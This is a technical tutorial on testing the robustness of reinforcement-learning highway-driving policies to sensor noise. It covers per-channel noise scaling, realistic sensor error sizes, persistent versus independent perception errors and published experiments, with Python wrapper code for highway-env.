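A metre of error matters far more in y, the lateral position, than in x, the position along the road. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 2 metres in 0.08 seconds, but a lateral error of 2 metres is enough to make a car appear to be on the boundary between two lanes. If a tester disturbs both channels at once and the policy crashes more often, the cause may be that the policy misjudges which lane cars are in, even when the error in x is much larger.

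Speed errors matter because they grow into position errors. An error of 1 m/s in another car's observed speed puts the predicted gap off by 3 metres after three seconds. Lateral speed needs special care because its values are small. A car that changes lanes in three seconds moves sideways at about 1.3 m/s, or 0.017 in normalised units, and the channel is close to zero the rest of the time. Noise with σ = 0.1 is therefore about six times as large as the signal during a lane change. Because this input hardly varies, training may also leave its weights near their random starting values. Large noise in the channel could then change the policy's actions for reasons unrelated to driving.

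Heading is not in the default table, but testers can add it as an angle in radians or as its cosine and sine. The simulator does not rescale any of these by default. A tester who uses the cosine and sine should add noise to the angle and then calculate both values from it. For a car driving straight, an angle error of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) changes the cosine by only 0.005, so separate noise with σ = 0.1 on the cosine is about twenty times too large. It also pushes the cosine above its maximum of 1 about half the time.

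Heading and lateral speed also depend on each other. A car at 25 m/s whose heading is 5.7 degrees off the road's direction moves sideways at about 2.5 m/s. If each channel gets separate noise, the policy receives two measurements of the same lane change with independent errors and can combine them. In a real system, both values often come from the same tracking software and their errors are correlated.

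Presence is a yes-or-no value, so its σ should stay at 0, as in the wrapper. Gaussian noise would also be an unreliable way to hide vehicles. For example, if the policy's code treated any value above 0.5 as a real vehicle, noise with σ = 0.1 would hide a vehicle only about once in 3.5 million readings.

The ego vehicle's own row needs separate σ values because different sensors supply it. On a straight road, the σ for x should be 0 because x doesn't affect which action is right. At 25 m/s, x also reaches the clipping limit about eight seconds from the start of the road. The ego vehicle's y shows which lane it is in, and a positioning system or a lane-detection camera would measure it. The vehicle's speed is measured mainly at the wheels and is usually more accurate than the estimated speed of another car.

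If a tester sets `absolute` to True, the other rows also contain positions on the road instead of distances from the ego vehicle. The policy then has to subtract two noisy numbers to find a gap, and the error of the difference is 1.41 times σ. With σ = 0.1, the error in the gap would be 28 metres instead of 20.

### Setting σ for several channels

The simplest test uses the same σ for every channel. Testers can then plot results against a single number, and others can repeat the test if they know the ranges the simulator uses to scale the channels. But those ranges also determine the relative size of the error in each channel. In highway-v0, the error is 12.5 times as large in x as in y, for reasons unrelated to sensors. Cui and colleagues instead set σ for each variable to a fraction of that variable's standard deviation, so a channel that hardly varies gets little noise. But the size of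 the error then depends on the traffic in which they measured that variation.

Setting σ for each channel in physical units avoids both problems. The tester divides the errors by the half-ranges and passes the result to the noise wrapper:

```python
half_range = np.array([1, 200, 16, 80, 80])    # presence, x, y, vx, vy
physical = np.array([0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2])   # -, m, m, m/s, m/s
sigma = physical / half_range                  # 0, 0.0025, 0.0125, 0.00375, 0.0025
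```

A fixed σ does not suit sensors whose errors grow with distance. An error in the measured angle to a car causes a lateral position error proportional to the car's distance, so half a degree becomes 0.26 metres at 30 metres and 0.87 metres at 100 metres. An error in the ego vehicle's heading rotates the measured positions of all other vehicles in the same direction. Adding noise separately to each row cannot reproduce this shared rotation.

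Distance estimates from a single camera get worse even faster. On a flat road, software can estimate the distance d to a car from the point where its tyres meet the road in the image:

d = fH / p

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the camera's height above the road, and p is how many pixels the point lies below the horizon. An error of one pixel in p changes the distance d by about d²/(fH). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera height of 1.2 metres, the change is 0.75 metres at 30 metres, 3 metres at 60 metres and 8.3 metres at 100 metres.

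The wrapper can calculate such a σ at every decision:

```python
def sigma_by_distance(clean):
    table = np.tile(sigma, (len(clean), 1))
    gap = 200 * np.abs(clean[1:, 1])           # metres, from the exact x
    table[1:, 1] = np.hypot(0.5, gap**2 / 1200) / 200
    table[0, 1] = 0                            # ego vehicle's own x
    return table
```

The function combines a fixed error of 0.5 metres with the camera error. It takes the exact observation because a σ based on the noisy distance would vary at random. In the wrapper's `_add` function, `sigma_by_distance(obs)` replaces `sigma` in the line that draws the noise.

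A σ that grows with distance makes an easier test than a fixed σ with the same average, because the nearest cars, which matter most for the next decision, get the smallest errors. It is also harder to summarise, since the tester has to report the formula, or at least σ at two or three distances.

### Channels and magnitudes in published tests

Published tests differ widely in what they disturb. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests policies on a simulated two-lane highway. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes driving a real car through an intersection with simulated traffic.

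*MADRaS* (Santara, Rudra and colleagues, 2020) is a driving simulator built on the open-source racing game TORCS. Its noise setting is either on or off, and the noise levels are listed in *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), a manual for the competition software. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) tests a policy that drives from camera images and readings of the car's own motion. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Mahesh Keswani and Raunak Bhattacharyya) uses recorded traffic scenes instead of a racing game.

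| Study | Date | Channels disturbed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 2020 | The car's own motion and place in its lane; distance, speed and acceleration of other cars | Uniform; in training, up to ±1 m and ±1 km/h for other cars and ±0.05 m for lane lines; multiples of these in the test |
| Santara and colleagues | 2020 | Distances to the edge of the track | Gaussian, σ = 20 m |
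| Guan and colleagues | 2021 | Deviation from the planned path; position, speed and heading of other vehicles | Gaussian, σ up to 0.10 m and 0.10° for the path, and 0.30 m, 0.30 m/s and 8.4° for other vehicles |
| Vasco and colleagues | 2024 | The car's own speed, acceleration, rotation and controls | Levels in percent, including 2%, 4% and 6% |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | December 2025 | Lidar distances | Gaussian, including σ = 0.5 m and 5 m |

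Duan and colleagues trained their policies with noise and then multiplied every error limit by a factor M. Across ten trained policies, the noise had little effect on reward up to M = 7. At M = 7, the distance to another car is off by up to 7 metres. A uniform error between −a and +a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so σ here is about 4 metres, or 0.02 in highway-env's default units. The researchers argued that current sensors easily meet this requirement.

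The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the policies were trained with the same kind of noise and an average reward can hide a few extra collisions. The policies also acted 40 times a second and adjusted steering and acceleration in small increments, so errors in opposite directions could largely cancel out. A highway-env policy that chooses a lane once a second would not benefit from this cancellation. The test design is still worth copying because it scales realistic errors in every channel by a single factor.

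Guan and colleagues used much smaller errors. Their highest noise level for another vehicle's position was 0.30 metres, which is 0.0015 in highway-env's x channel, or about one sixty-seventh of σ = 0.1. They made one left turn at each of seven levels, including zero. The spread of the steering angle, acceleration, sideways speed and rate of turn hardly changed up to the fourth level. It grew at higher levels but stayed within a range they considered reasonable. One run per level is too few to estimate how often the car would crash, and a safety shield also guarded against collisions.

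Heading was probably the most demanding channel in that test. Training used a 2.5-second lookahead. For another vehicle driving at 10 m/s, a heading error of 8.4 degrees shifts its predicted position by about 3.7 metres over that time. The error in its starting position adds only 0.3 metres.

The MADRaS experiment shows how much exact information can remain when a noise setting is on. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* says the setting affects only the range finders, which have a range of 200 metres. It gives σ as 10% of that range for track edges (20 metres), 2% for opponents (4 metres) and 1% for a narrow forward-looking sensor (2 metres). A tester should check the code, because if the software applies the percentage to each reading, σ for a track edge 50 metres away is 5 metres. Either way, the policies still received their exact speed, angle and position across the track, so they could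 stay on the track with little help from the noisy channel.

Santara and colleagues trained policies with different combinations of observation and action noise, then tested all of them with both. On average, policies trained without noise covered 38% of a lap, compared with 19% for those trained with observation noise alone and 68% for those trained with observation noise and strong action noise. These scores do not isolate the effect of observation noise, because every test also included strong action noise. The policies trained with observation noise alone may have scored low because they had not practiced with action noise.

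Vasco and colleagues give the noise levels in their Gran Turismo tests as percentages, without stating what they are percentages of. All of their policies completed laps at 2% noise and a third did at 4%, but none could drive with noise above 6%. If the percentage refers to the current reading, 2% noise at 50 m/s is 1 m/s, and a sideways speed of zero gets no noise. If it refers to a fixed range, the noise level is the same at every speed, which would be a very different test of the policy.

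Vasco and colleagues followed the procedure in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used uniform noise. That paper's policy beat the fastest human lap with up to 2% noise and avoided the edges of the track with up to 9%. It was not necessarily more robust than Vasco and colleagues' policy, because it had different inputs, including distances to the track's edge, and chose an action 60 times a second instead of 10.

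Vasco and colleagues also tested the camera images separately by turning random pixels black. The policies consistently completed laps with up to 10% of pixels missing but completed none at 20%. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers instead blacked out pixels that an analysis had marked as important for steering, although these made up at most about 5% of the image. The number of disturbed values is therefore a poor measure of difficulty if the policy relies on only a few of them.

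### Keswani and Bhattacharyya's lidar experiment

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested whether giving a policy a forecast of danger makes it less sensitive to noise. They used five learning algorithms that maximise reward while trying to keep a separate measure, the cost, below a limit. For each algorithm, they trained one policy in the usual way and another with Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (SRPL), which adds an input from a learned model. The model estimates how many steps remain before a collision or a departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead.

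The researchers trained the policies on 5,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. MetaDrive replayed the scenes with vehicles that could react to the ego vehicle. Training took 3.84 million steps and used four seeds. The observation contained 120 lidar distances, 12 distances to the edge of the road, the ego vehicle's steering, heading and speed, its distance from the planned route, and ten points along that route.

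The noise test used 500 scenes per noise level. It added noise to the lidar but kept the route exact, so the noise mainly affected how well the policy could detect other road users and obstacles. The cost was 2 for each step with a collision and 2 for each step off the road.

SRPL made the clearest difference for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO's average cost stayed below 3 at every noise level with SRPL, but without it rose from about 2 in clean conditions to more than 10, even at what the researchers called relatively low noise levels. The other SRPL policies also kept their costs between 0 and 3 as noise increased, while costs rose for the policies without it. SRPL policies earned higher rewards at low and moderate noise levels, but very strong noise degraded their performance too.

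A cost of 10 equals five penalised steps. These could come from five separate collisions or one short trip off the road, so the cost does not measure the collision rate. The researchers tested significance only for the drives without noise.

Part of SRPL's benefit for CPO may come from more cautious driving, which leaves more room for error before noise causes a crash. In 1,000 clean scenes, the SRPL version had a lower cost than ordinary CPO (1.52 vs. 2.00), but it also earned less reward (67.8 vs. 76.3) and reached its destination less often (82% vs. 88% of scenes).

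To find out why SRPL helped, the researchers also compared the two CPO policies' actions on 100 observations, with and without noise, in an open-loop test where the actions did not affect later observations. SRPL reduced the variance of the actions by 3.5 percentage points at σ = 0.01 and by 79.7 points at σ = 0.1. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation that the forecast acts as a stabilising signal.

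The lidar's 50-metre range was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.01 or 0.1 on that scale is equivalent to 0.5 or 5 metres. These levels are 25 and 250 times AWSIM's default lidar error of 2 centimetres. The larger one also creates false obstacles. A beam that hits nothing reads 50 metres, but with a σ of 5 metres, about 2% of such beams would read less than 40. If 100 of the 120 beams hit nothing, the policy receives about two of these false readings at every decision. With a σ of 0.5 metres, a beam that hits nothing would practically never read less than 47 metres.

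A tester who repeats the experiment should give the forecasting model the same noisy readings as the policy. A forecast made from noise-free readings would give the policy information about dangers that the noise is meant to hide.

### The size of real sensor errors

The following values are rough engineering figures for sensors in good conditions. The actual sensor's specification should replace them where available. The last column uses the default ranges of highway-v0.

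| Sensor and quantity | Typical error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, distance to a surface | 0.02–0.05 m | 0.0001–0.00025 in x |
| Radar, distance | 0.1–0.5 m | 0.0005–0.0025 in x |
| Radar, speed towards or away from the sensor | 0.03–0.1 m/s | 0.0004–0.0013 in vx |
| Standard satellite positioning | 1–5 m | 0.06–0.31 in the ego vehicle's y |
| Satellite positioning with real-time corrections (RTK) | 0.01–0.05 m | 0.0006–0.003 in the ego vehicle's y |
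| Single camera, one-pixel error at 30 m and 100 m | 0.75 m and 8.3 m | 0.004 and 0.04 in x |

No single σ can be realistic for both a radar distance and the position of a car that finds its lane by standard satellite positioning. A σ of 0.1 is about right for the satellite position but at least 40 times too large for the radar distance.

Specifications do not always give a standard deviation σ. If "±10 cm" means 95% of errors fall within that limit, σ is about 5 cm. If it is a hard limit and all errors inside it are equally likely, σ is 5.8 cm. The accuracy of satellite receivers is often specified by the circular error probable, the radius that contains half of all position readings. Dividing it by 1.18 gives σ for each horizontal direction, if the errors are Gaussian and equally large in both.

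The sensor's error is also only a lower bound on the error in an object list. A lidar behind another car measures the distance to that car's rear bumper, while highway-env's table gives the distance to the car's centre. If the detection software assumes that a 5-metre car is 4 metres long, it places the centre half a metre too close, however precise the lidar is. For a policy that receives an object list, the best source for the noise level is therefore the measured error of the detection and tracking software, recorded separately for near and distant vehicles.

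### Choosing a range of levels

A tester can build the noise levels around a real error size as follows:

1. Print the observation's ranges and write down h for every channel.
2. List the channels that a real system would measure with an error. Set σ to 0 for the rest, including presence and the ego vehicle's x.
3. Find a realistic σ for each remaining channel, in physical units and at a stated distance.
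4. Multiply all of these values by a common factor k, starting at 0 and 1 and then doubling it. This keeps the balance between the channels fixed, as M did in Duan and colleagues' test.
5. Stop when the policy clearly fails or the scene is no longer readable.
6. Repeat one of the harmful levels with noise in a single channel at a time.

With the illustrative values from the code above, the levels look like this:

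| k | x | y | vx | vy | Cars that appear in the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m/s | almost none |
| 2 | 1 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s | almost none |
| 4 | 2 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1% |
| 8 | 4 m | 1.6 m | 2.4 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 21% |
| 16 | 8 m | 3.2 m | 4.8 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 53% |

The last column applies to a car in the centre of its lane with lanes on both sides. Its values jump between k = 4 and k = 8, so a sudden rise in collisions between those levels could come from lane confusion alone. Adding a level at k = 6 would show the change in more detail, and the single-channel runs would show whether y is responsible.

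To compare the results with earlier work, the tester can add one run with the same σ and ranges as that work. The results should list each σ in both normalised and physical units, along with the ranges, the number of lanes and any channels without noise.

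## Independent noise compared with errors that last

The noise level σ describes how large the errors are but not how long they last. With independent noise, a car that appears 1 metre too close at one decision may appear 1 metre too far away at the next. A badly calibrated camera can make the same car appear 1 metre too close for a whole drive. Both errors have the same typical size, but the policy has a chance to recover only from the brief one.

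*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) names three common classes of perception error: random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. Of these, the usual Gaussian test covers only measurement noise. It also leaves out missed objects and ghost objects, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lists separately from inaccurate measurements.

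### Averaging and differencing

Suppose a policy with memory averages its last ten readings of a constant distance. If the errors are independent with σ = 1 metre, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32 metres. If the error is a constant bias of 1 metre, the average is still wrong by 1 metre.

Most real errors lie between these extremes. The simplest model for them is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each error is a fraction of the previous one plus something new:

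e_t = ρe_{t−1} + σ√(1 − ρ²) w_t

Here w_t is a Gaussian random number drawn at each step with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between one error and the next. The square root keeps the standard deviation of the errors at σ for any ρ. Setting ρ to 0 gives independent noise, and setting it to 1 gives a constant bias.

Over a long series of readings, correlation multiplies the variance of the average by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so about 19 frames are as informative as one independent frame. Averaging only ten such frames reduces a 1-metre error to 0.85 metres.

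Some policies have to work out speed from changes in position, for example because they receive stacked images. For them, independent noise is the harder case. The error in a speed calculated from two readings Δt apart is

σ_speed = σ√(2(1 − ρ)) / Δt

With independent noise of 0.5 metres and readings 0.1 seconds apart, this is about 7 m/s. A constant bias cancels out completely.

| Type of error | Average of ten readings, σ = 1 m | Speed from two readings 0.1 s apart, σ = 0.5 m |
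|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.32 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.9 | 0.85 m | 2.2 m/s |
| Bias | 1 m | 0 m/s |

A policy can reduce the speed error by using more readings. Fitting a straight line through ten independent readings lowers it from 7.1 to about 0.55 m/s. Policies that use highway-env's default table can read the speeds directly.

The value of ρ means little without the time between readings. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time version of the same model, avoids this problem by using a time constant τ:

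de = −(e/τ) dt + σ√(2/τ) dW

The first term pulls the error back towards zero, and dW adds new randomness. Sampling this process every Δt seconds gives exactly the autoregressive model above, with ρ = exp(−Δt/τ). A correlation of 0.9 at intervals of 0.1 seconds corresponds to a τ of 0.95 seconds. At highway-env's default of one decision per second, the same process has a correlation of only 0.35. Testers should therefore report τ in seconds.

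How long an error lasts also matters for a policy without memory, because it can still correct one bad decision at the next. Suppose the error in the measured distance to a car has a σ of 2 metres. With independent noise, the chance that the car appears more than 2 metres too far away at five decisions in a row is about 1 in 10,000. With a constant bias drawn from the same distribution, it is 16%.

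Real vehicles may also filter out some of the errors that independent noise produces. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested software that checks whether an object's movement is plausible. In one scenario, the software caught more than 95% of brief position errors above 0.4 metres. It did worse when errors persisted across several frames, because a car that is consistently detected in the wrong place still appears to move plausibly.

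### Turlej's experiment

In *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Turlej (2023) used PPO to train three highway policies that differed only in the errors in their training data. One was trained on true data, one on data with independent errors, and one on data with errors that lasted. The policies controlled steering and acceleration directly, ten times a second. Their training roads were randomly generated highways with one to four lanes, curves, merging lanes and exits.

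The two error settings differed in several ways:

| | Independent errors | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and size of vehicles | New Gaussian error at every step | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process |
| Vehicles coming into view | No delay | Delay of at least 0.3 s |
| Missed objects | 10% chance per step, for one step | 0.1% chance per step, for at least 1.47 s |
| Ghost objects | 5.75% chance per step, for one step | 1.75% chance per step, for at least 0.5 s |

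The thesis labels the durations in the last column as means, but its formulas make them minimums. Both settings also disturbed the lane markings.

Turlej then tested every policy in all three settings, with 100 episodes in each. An episode ended after a collision or 1,000 simulation steps. The table gives the share of episodes that failed:

| Policy trained on | Tested on true data | Tested on independent errors | Tested on lasting errors |
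|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 3% | 48% | 84% |
| Independent errors | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Lasting errors | 3% | 2% | 3% |

A tester who used only independent errors would have measured a 7% failure rate for the second policy and passed it, although it failed almost four times as often when errors lasted.

The policy trained on true data crashed mainly because it overreacted. When a car ahead or a ghost suddenly appeared, it steered so sharply that it often hit a road barrier or another vehicle. Barrier crashes were the most common reason episodes ended early. In training, this policy had always seen other cars as soon as they came into range, so it had no practice with cars that suddenly appeared nearby. With independent errors, it reacted just as sharply, but most errors disappeared before the reaction caused a crash.

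The policy trained on lasting errors kept larger distances and drove 2 to 3 m/s slower than the one trained on independent errors, so some of its advantage may come from general caution. When tested with independent errors, it failed in 2% of episodes and the other policy in 7%, but with 100 episodes each, that difference could easily be chance. The much larger gaps in the last column are unlikely to be chance.

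The failure rates may also leave out some episodes that ended early. If only 3% of episodes had stopped before 1,000 steps, the average length would have been at least 970 steps. The policy trained on lasting errors averaged 911 in its own setting, so at least 9% of its episodes must have ended early, perhaps because of a rule other than the one for collisions.

Turlej also ran each policy through 100 variants of six short scenarios, which were difficult by design and may have included unavoidable collisions. The columns show the crash rate of each policy by its training data:

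| Scenario | True data | Independent errors | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead, invisible for the first 2 s | 16% | 23% | 6% |
| Speed of the car ahead always reads 20 m/s too high | 41% | 73% | 31% |
| New error in that speed at every step, σ = 10 m/s | 45% | 30% | 24% |
| New error in lateral position at every step, σ = 3.5 m | 26% | 37% | 12% |
| Car ahead repeatedly disappears for 0.2 s | 12% | 14% | 6% |
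| Lane markings disappear for single steps | 11% | 6% | 4% |

The policy trained on independent errors did worse than the one trained on true data in four of the six scenarios. Only the difference for the constant speed error, 73% against 41%, is clearly too large to be chance. In that scenario, the position readings were correct and showed the gap closing, while the speed reading made the car ahead appear fast. Training with independent errors may have taught the policy to smooth out sudden changes in its input, which does not help when a reading is always wrong.

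The two speed scenarios come closest to isolating the effect of duration, because they share the same starting conditions and disturb the same channel. But the constant error was also larger and always made the car ahead look faster.

The late-detection results need some caution. In about 70% of variants, with the settings in the thesis, an ego vehicle that kept its lane and speed would hit the slow car before that car became visible. The crash rates are much lower, so the actual scenario was probably milder than the one described.

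The main experiment cannot show which kind of lasting error caused the damage, because the settings differed in several ways. If the sensors updated every 0.1 seconds, each vehicle was missing about 10% of the time in the independent setting but less than 2% in the lasting one, apart from the initial delay. At least one ghost was present about a third of the time in the lasting setting, compared with 6% in the independent one. Turlej also trained only one policy per setting, so some of the differences could come from the training seed.

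### How long an object stays missing

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) provide cleaner evidence on duration in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator where it followed another car to a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined whether the car was visible to Apollo or missing, and at each step the chain either stayed in its current state or switched. This let the researchers vary the share of time the car was missing separately from the average length of the gaps.

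The share of drives without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect. Even when Apollo rarely detected the car, it could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

A worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) helps explain why. Its tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 10% of frames independently, the chance that 14 given frames are all misses is 1 in 100 trillion. If it still misses 10% of frames overall, but each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

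A gap in perception data can still affect the controller after the gap ends. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from the perception data for more than 0.4 seconds during simulated highway driving, and the ego vehicle crashed in 27.3% of runs. These crashes happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

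A tracker can fill a gap in detections by predicting where the object has gone, but this often fails. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers the same detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right position and identity in 45% of cases. Five of the seven did so in fewer than 1%.

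Piazzoni and colleagues also tested a tracker that detected a pedestrian in every frame but sometimes labelled the person as a new pedestrian. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake when the person crossed its path. In the same scenario, Gaussian position noise of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in angle made little difference to safety. In a second scenario, with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even without noise, so that scenario can't be used to judge its tolerance of noise.

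### Measured errors of perception systems

A perception error model takes the true list of objects and returns the list that a real perception system might have produced. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers set the model's parameters by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) instead fitted them to data from running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. They divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility in each. Each combination of zone and visibility level has its own Markov chain for missed objects, and its own average and spread for errors in distance and angle.

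The fitted detection rates depended on the sensors and generally fell with distance and occlusion. The researchers ran three simulated scenarios 500 times for each set of sensors. With the camera-only model, the car came within 1 metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. It never came that close with lidar, or with camera, lidar and radar together. The camera-only model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision.

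This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that position noise was harmless, but the fitted errors include an average offset in each zone, which does not cancel out over time as the hand-set noise does. The model cannot produce ghosts. It also cannot capture gaps that begin and end between two labels, because nuScenes labels objects only twice a second.

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, tested whether Gaussian noise resembles real perception errors. They gave a motion planner the output of a real perception system, then replaced it with simulated versions and compared the planned paths. After three seconds, the paths under Gaussian noise with random misses were 15.9 centimetres from those under real perception. With no noise, the difference was 9.5 centimetres. A neural network that took the surrounding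 scene into account reduced it to 5.6 centimetres.

Gaussian noise did reproduce most of the planner's collisions, at the cost of many false alarms. The published scores imply the following numbers for every 100 scenarios in which the planner collided with real perception:

| Simulated perception | Real collisions reproduced | Extra collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 58 | 10 |
| Gaussian noise and random misses | 93 | about 170 |
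| Neural network using the scene | 74 | 14 |

A Gaussian test may therefore work as a rough screen for fragile planners, but its collision rate is a poor estimate of the real one. Fitting a more flexible distribution to the measured errors did not help, because the sampled errors still did not depend on the object or its surroundings.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) came to a similar conclusion with newer camera-based detectors. It measured how far each error model's position errors differed from those of a real detector, with 0 as a perfect match. For one detector, a fixed Gaussian scored 0.479, models that process each object separately scored 0.116 to 0.162, and the paper's own model, which processes the whole scene together, scored 0.053. That model can also reproduce duplicate detections of one car and errors shared across a group, such as a row of parked cars.

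Real errors can also have heavy tails, meaning very large errors are more common than a Gaussian predicts. Replacing the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution in one of Hanselmann and colleagues' simpler models improved its position score from 0.138 to 0.117 but worsened its speed score from 0.274 to 0.333. The shape of the distribution seems to matter less than accounting for which objects are hard to see.

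Heavy tails can also arise when periods of small errors alternate with periods of large ones. Suppose σ is 0.5 metres 90% of the time and 3 metres the rest. The overall standard deviation is 1.06 metres, but 2.9% of readings have errors more than three times that size, about eleven times as many as with a single Gaussian. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) found such switching in three real traffic datasets, where the periods of large errors often started when a car cut in or braked. Those were errors in predicting where cars would go, so perception errors may behave differently.

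Other work supports the idea that perception errors have a pattern over time. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models fitted to recorded drives that predict each sensor error partly from the previous one. In *TRIM* (2026), a monitor tracking a lidar detector's internal signals over several frames flagged missed objects better than one using a single frame.

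Testers should be careful about borrowing an error model from another dataset. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a low-compute detector with a full one. A profile fitted to more than 46,000 objects from the KITTI driving dataset predicted a difference of 0.34 in the share of objects each detected, but the difference measured on the study's own data was 0.12.

### Adding lasting errors to the wrapper

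A lasting error has to be attached to a vehicle rather than a row of the table, because an error attached to row 2 would jump to a different car whenever the row order changed. The following class extends the earlier wrapper and builds the table from the simulator's list of vehicles. It assumes highway-v0 with the default observation.

```python
class LastingErrors(GaussianNoise):
    half = np.array([200, 16, 80, 80])        # x, y, vx, vy in m and m/s

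    def __init__(self, env, sigma, drift, bias, rho=0.9,
                 miss=(0, 1), ghost=(0, 1), noise_seed=0):
        super().__init__(env, sigma, noise_seed)
        self.drift, self.bias, self.rho = drift, bias, rho
        self.miss, self.ghost = miss, ghost   # chances to start and to end

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.errors, self.ghosts = {}, []
        return super().reset(**kwargs)

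    def _add(self, obs, sigma):
        sim, rng = self.unwrapped, self.rng
        state = lambda car: np.r_[car.position, car.velocity]
        ego, rows = state(sim.vehicle), []
        for car in sim.road.vehicles:
            if car is sim.vehicle:
                continue
            if car not in self.errors:
                self.errors[car] = [rng.normal(0, self.bias),
                                    rng.normal(0, self.drift), False]
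            bias, drift, hidden = self.errors[car]
            drift = (self.rho * drift
                     + np.sqrt(1 - self.rho**2) * rng.normal(0, self.drift))
            if rng.random() < self.miss[hidden]:
                hidden = not hidden
            self.errors[car] = [bias, drift, hidden]
            noise = bias + drift + rng.normal(0, sigma)
            if not hidden:
                rows.append(state(car) - ego + noise)

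        self.ghosts = [g for g in self.ghosts if rng.random() >= self.ghost[1]]
        for g in self.ghosts:                 # ghosts keep their speed
            g[0] += g[2] / sim.config["policy_frequency"]
        if rng.random() < self.ghost[0]:      # new ghost, 20-80 m ahead
            self.ghosts.append(np.array([ego[0] + rng.uniform(20, 80),

4.0 * rng.integers(4),

ego[2] + rng.normal(0, 3), 0.0]))
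        rows += [g - ego for g in self.ghosts]

        rows = sorted((r for r in rows if -10 < r[0] < 200),
                      key=lambda r: abs(r[0]))
        out = np.zeros_like(obs)
        out[0] = obs[0]                       # ego vehicle stays exact
        for i, r in enumerate(rows[:len(obs) - 1], start=1):
            out[i] = np.r_[1, np.clip(r / self.half, -1, 1)]
        return out
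```

The tester gives `sigma` (independent noise), `drift` (correlated noise) and `bias` as four values each, in metres and metres per second:

```python
env = LastingErrors(gym.make("highway-v0"),
                    sigma=[0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2], drift=[0] * 4, bias=[0] * 4)
```

With all errors at zero, the table should match the simulator's own to within rounding.

To find out which kind of error matters, the tester should change one property at a time:

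1. **Duration of measurement errors.** Run the same four values first as `sigma`, then as `drift`, then as `bias`, with the other two at zero. The size of the errors stays the same and only their duration changes. For a mixture, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squares.
2. **Duration of misses.** Compare `miss=(0.05, 0.95)` with `miss=(0.0175, 0.333)`. Each vehicle is missing about 5% of the time in both, but the average gap is about one decision in the first and three in the second.
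3. **Ghosts.** Compare `ghost=(0.04, 1)` with `ghost=(0.01, 0.25)`. The average number of ghosts is the same, but they last one decision in the first and four on average in the second.
4. **Everything together.** Combine the errors only after the separate runs, to see whether they make each other worse.

At the default rate, the shortest gap is one decision, or one second. Testing a gap of 0.4 seconds requires a higher decision rate and a policy trained at that rate. The tester must also recalculate ρ from τ and convert the chances of misses and ghosts from per second to per decision.

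Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados provide a useful template for a realistic mixture. Their moderate setting gives each pedestrian a lasting position error with a σ of 0.06 metres and adds fresh noise of 0.02 metres in every frame. Gaps start in 1% of frames and last up to a second. They chose these values for people near a robot, so a highway test needs larger ones, but the lasting error can stay larger than the fresh noise.

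A bias can also drift slowly. The *Sensors* page in the documentation for MVSim, a robot simulator, describes a motion sensor whose bias changes at each step by a Gaussian amount with variance σ_rw²Δt. Unlike the autoregressive error, this bias is not pulled back toward zero, so its typical size keeps growing. If a tester applied it to position with σ_rw = 0.1 metres per square-root second, the typical bias would reach 0.63 metres after a 40-second episode.

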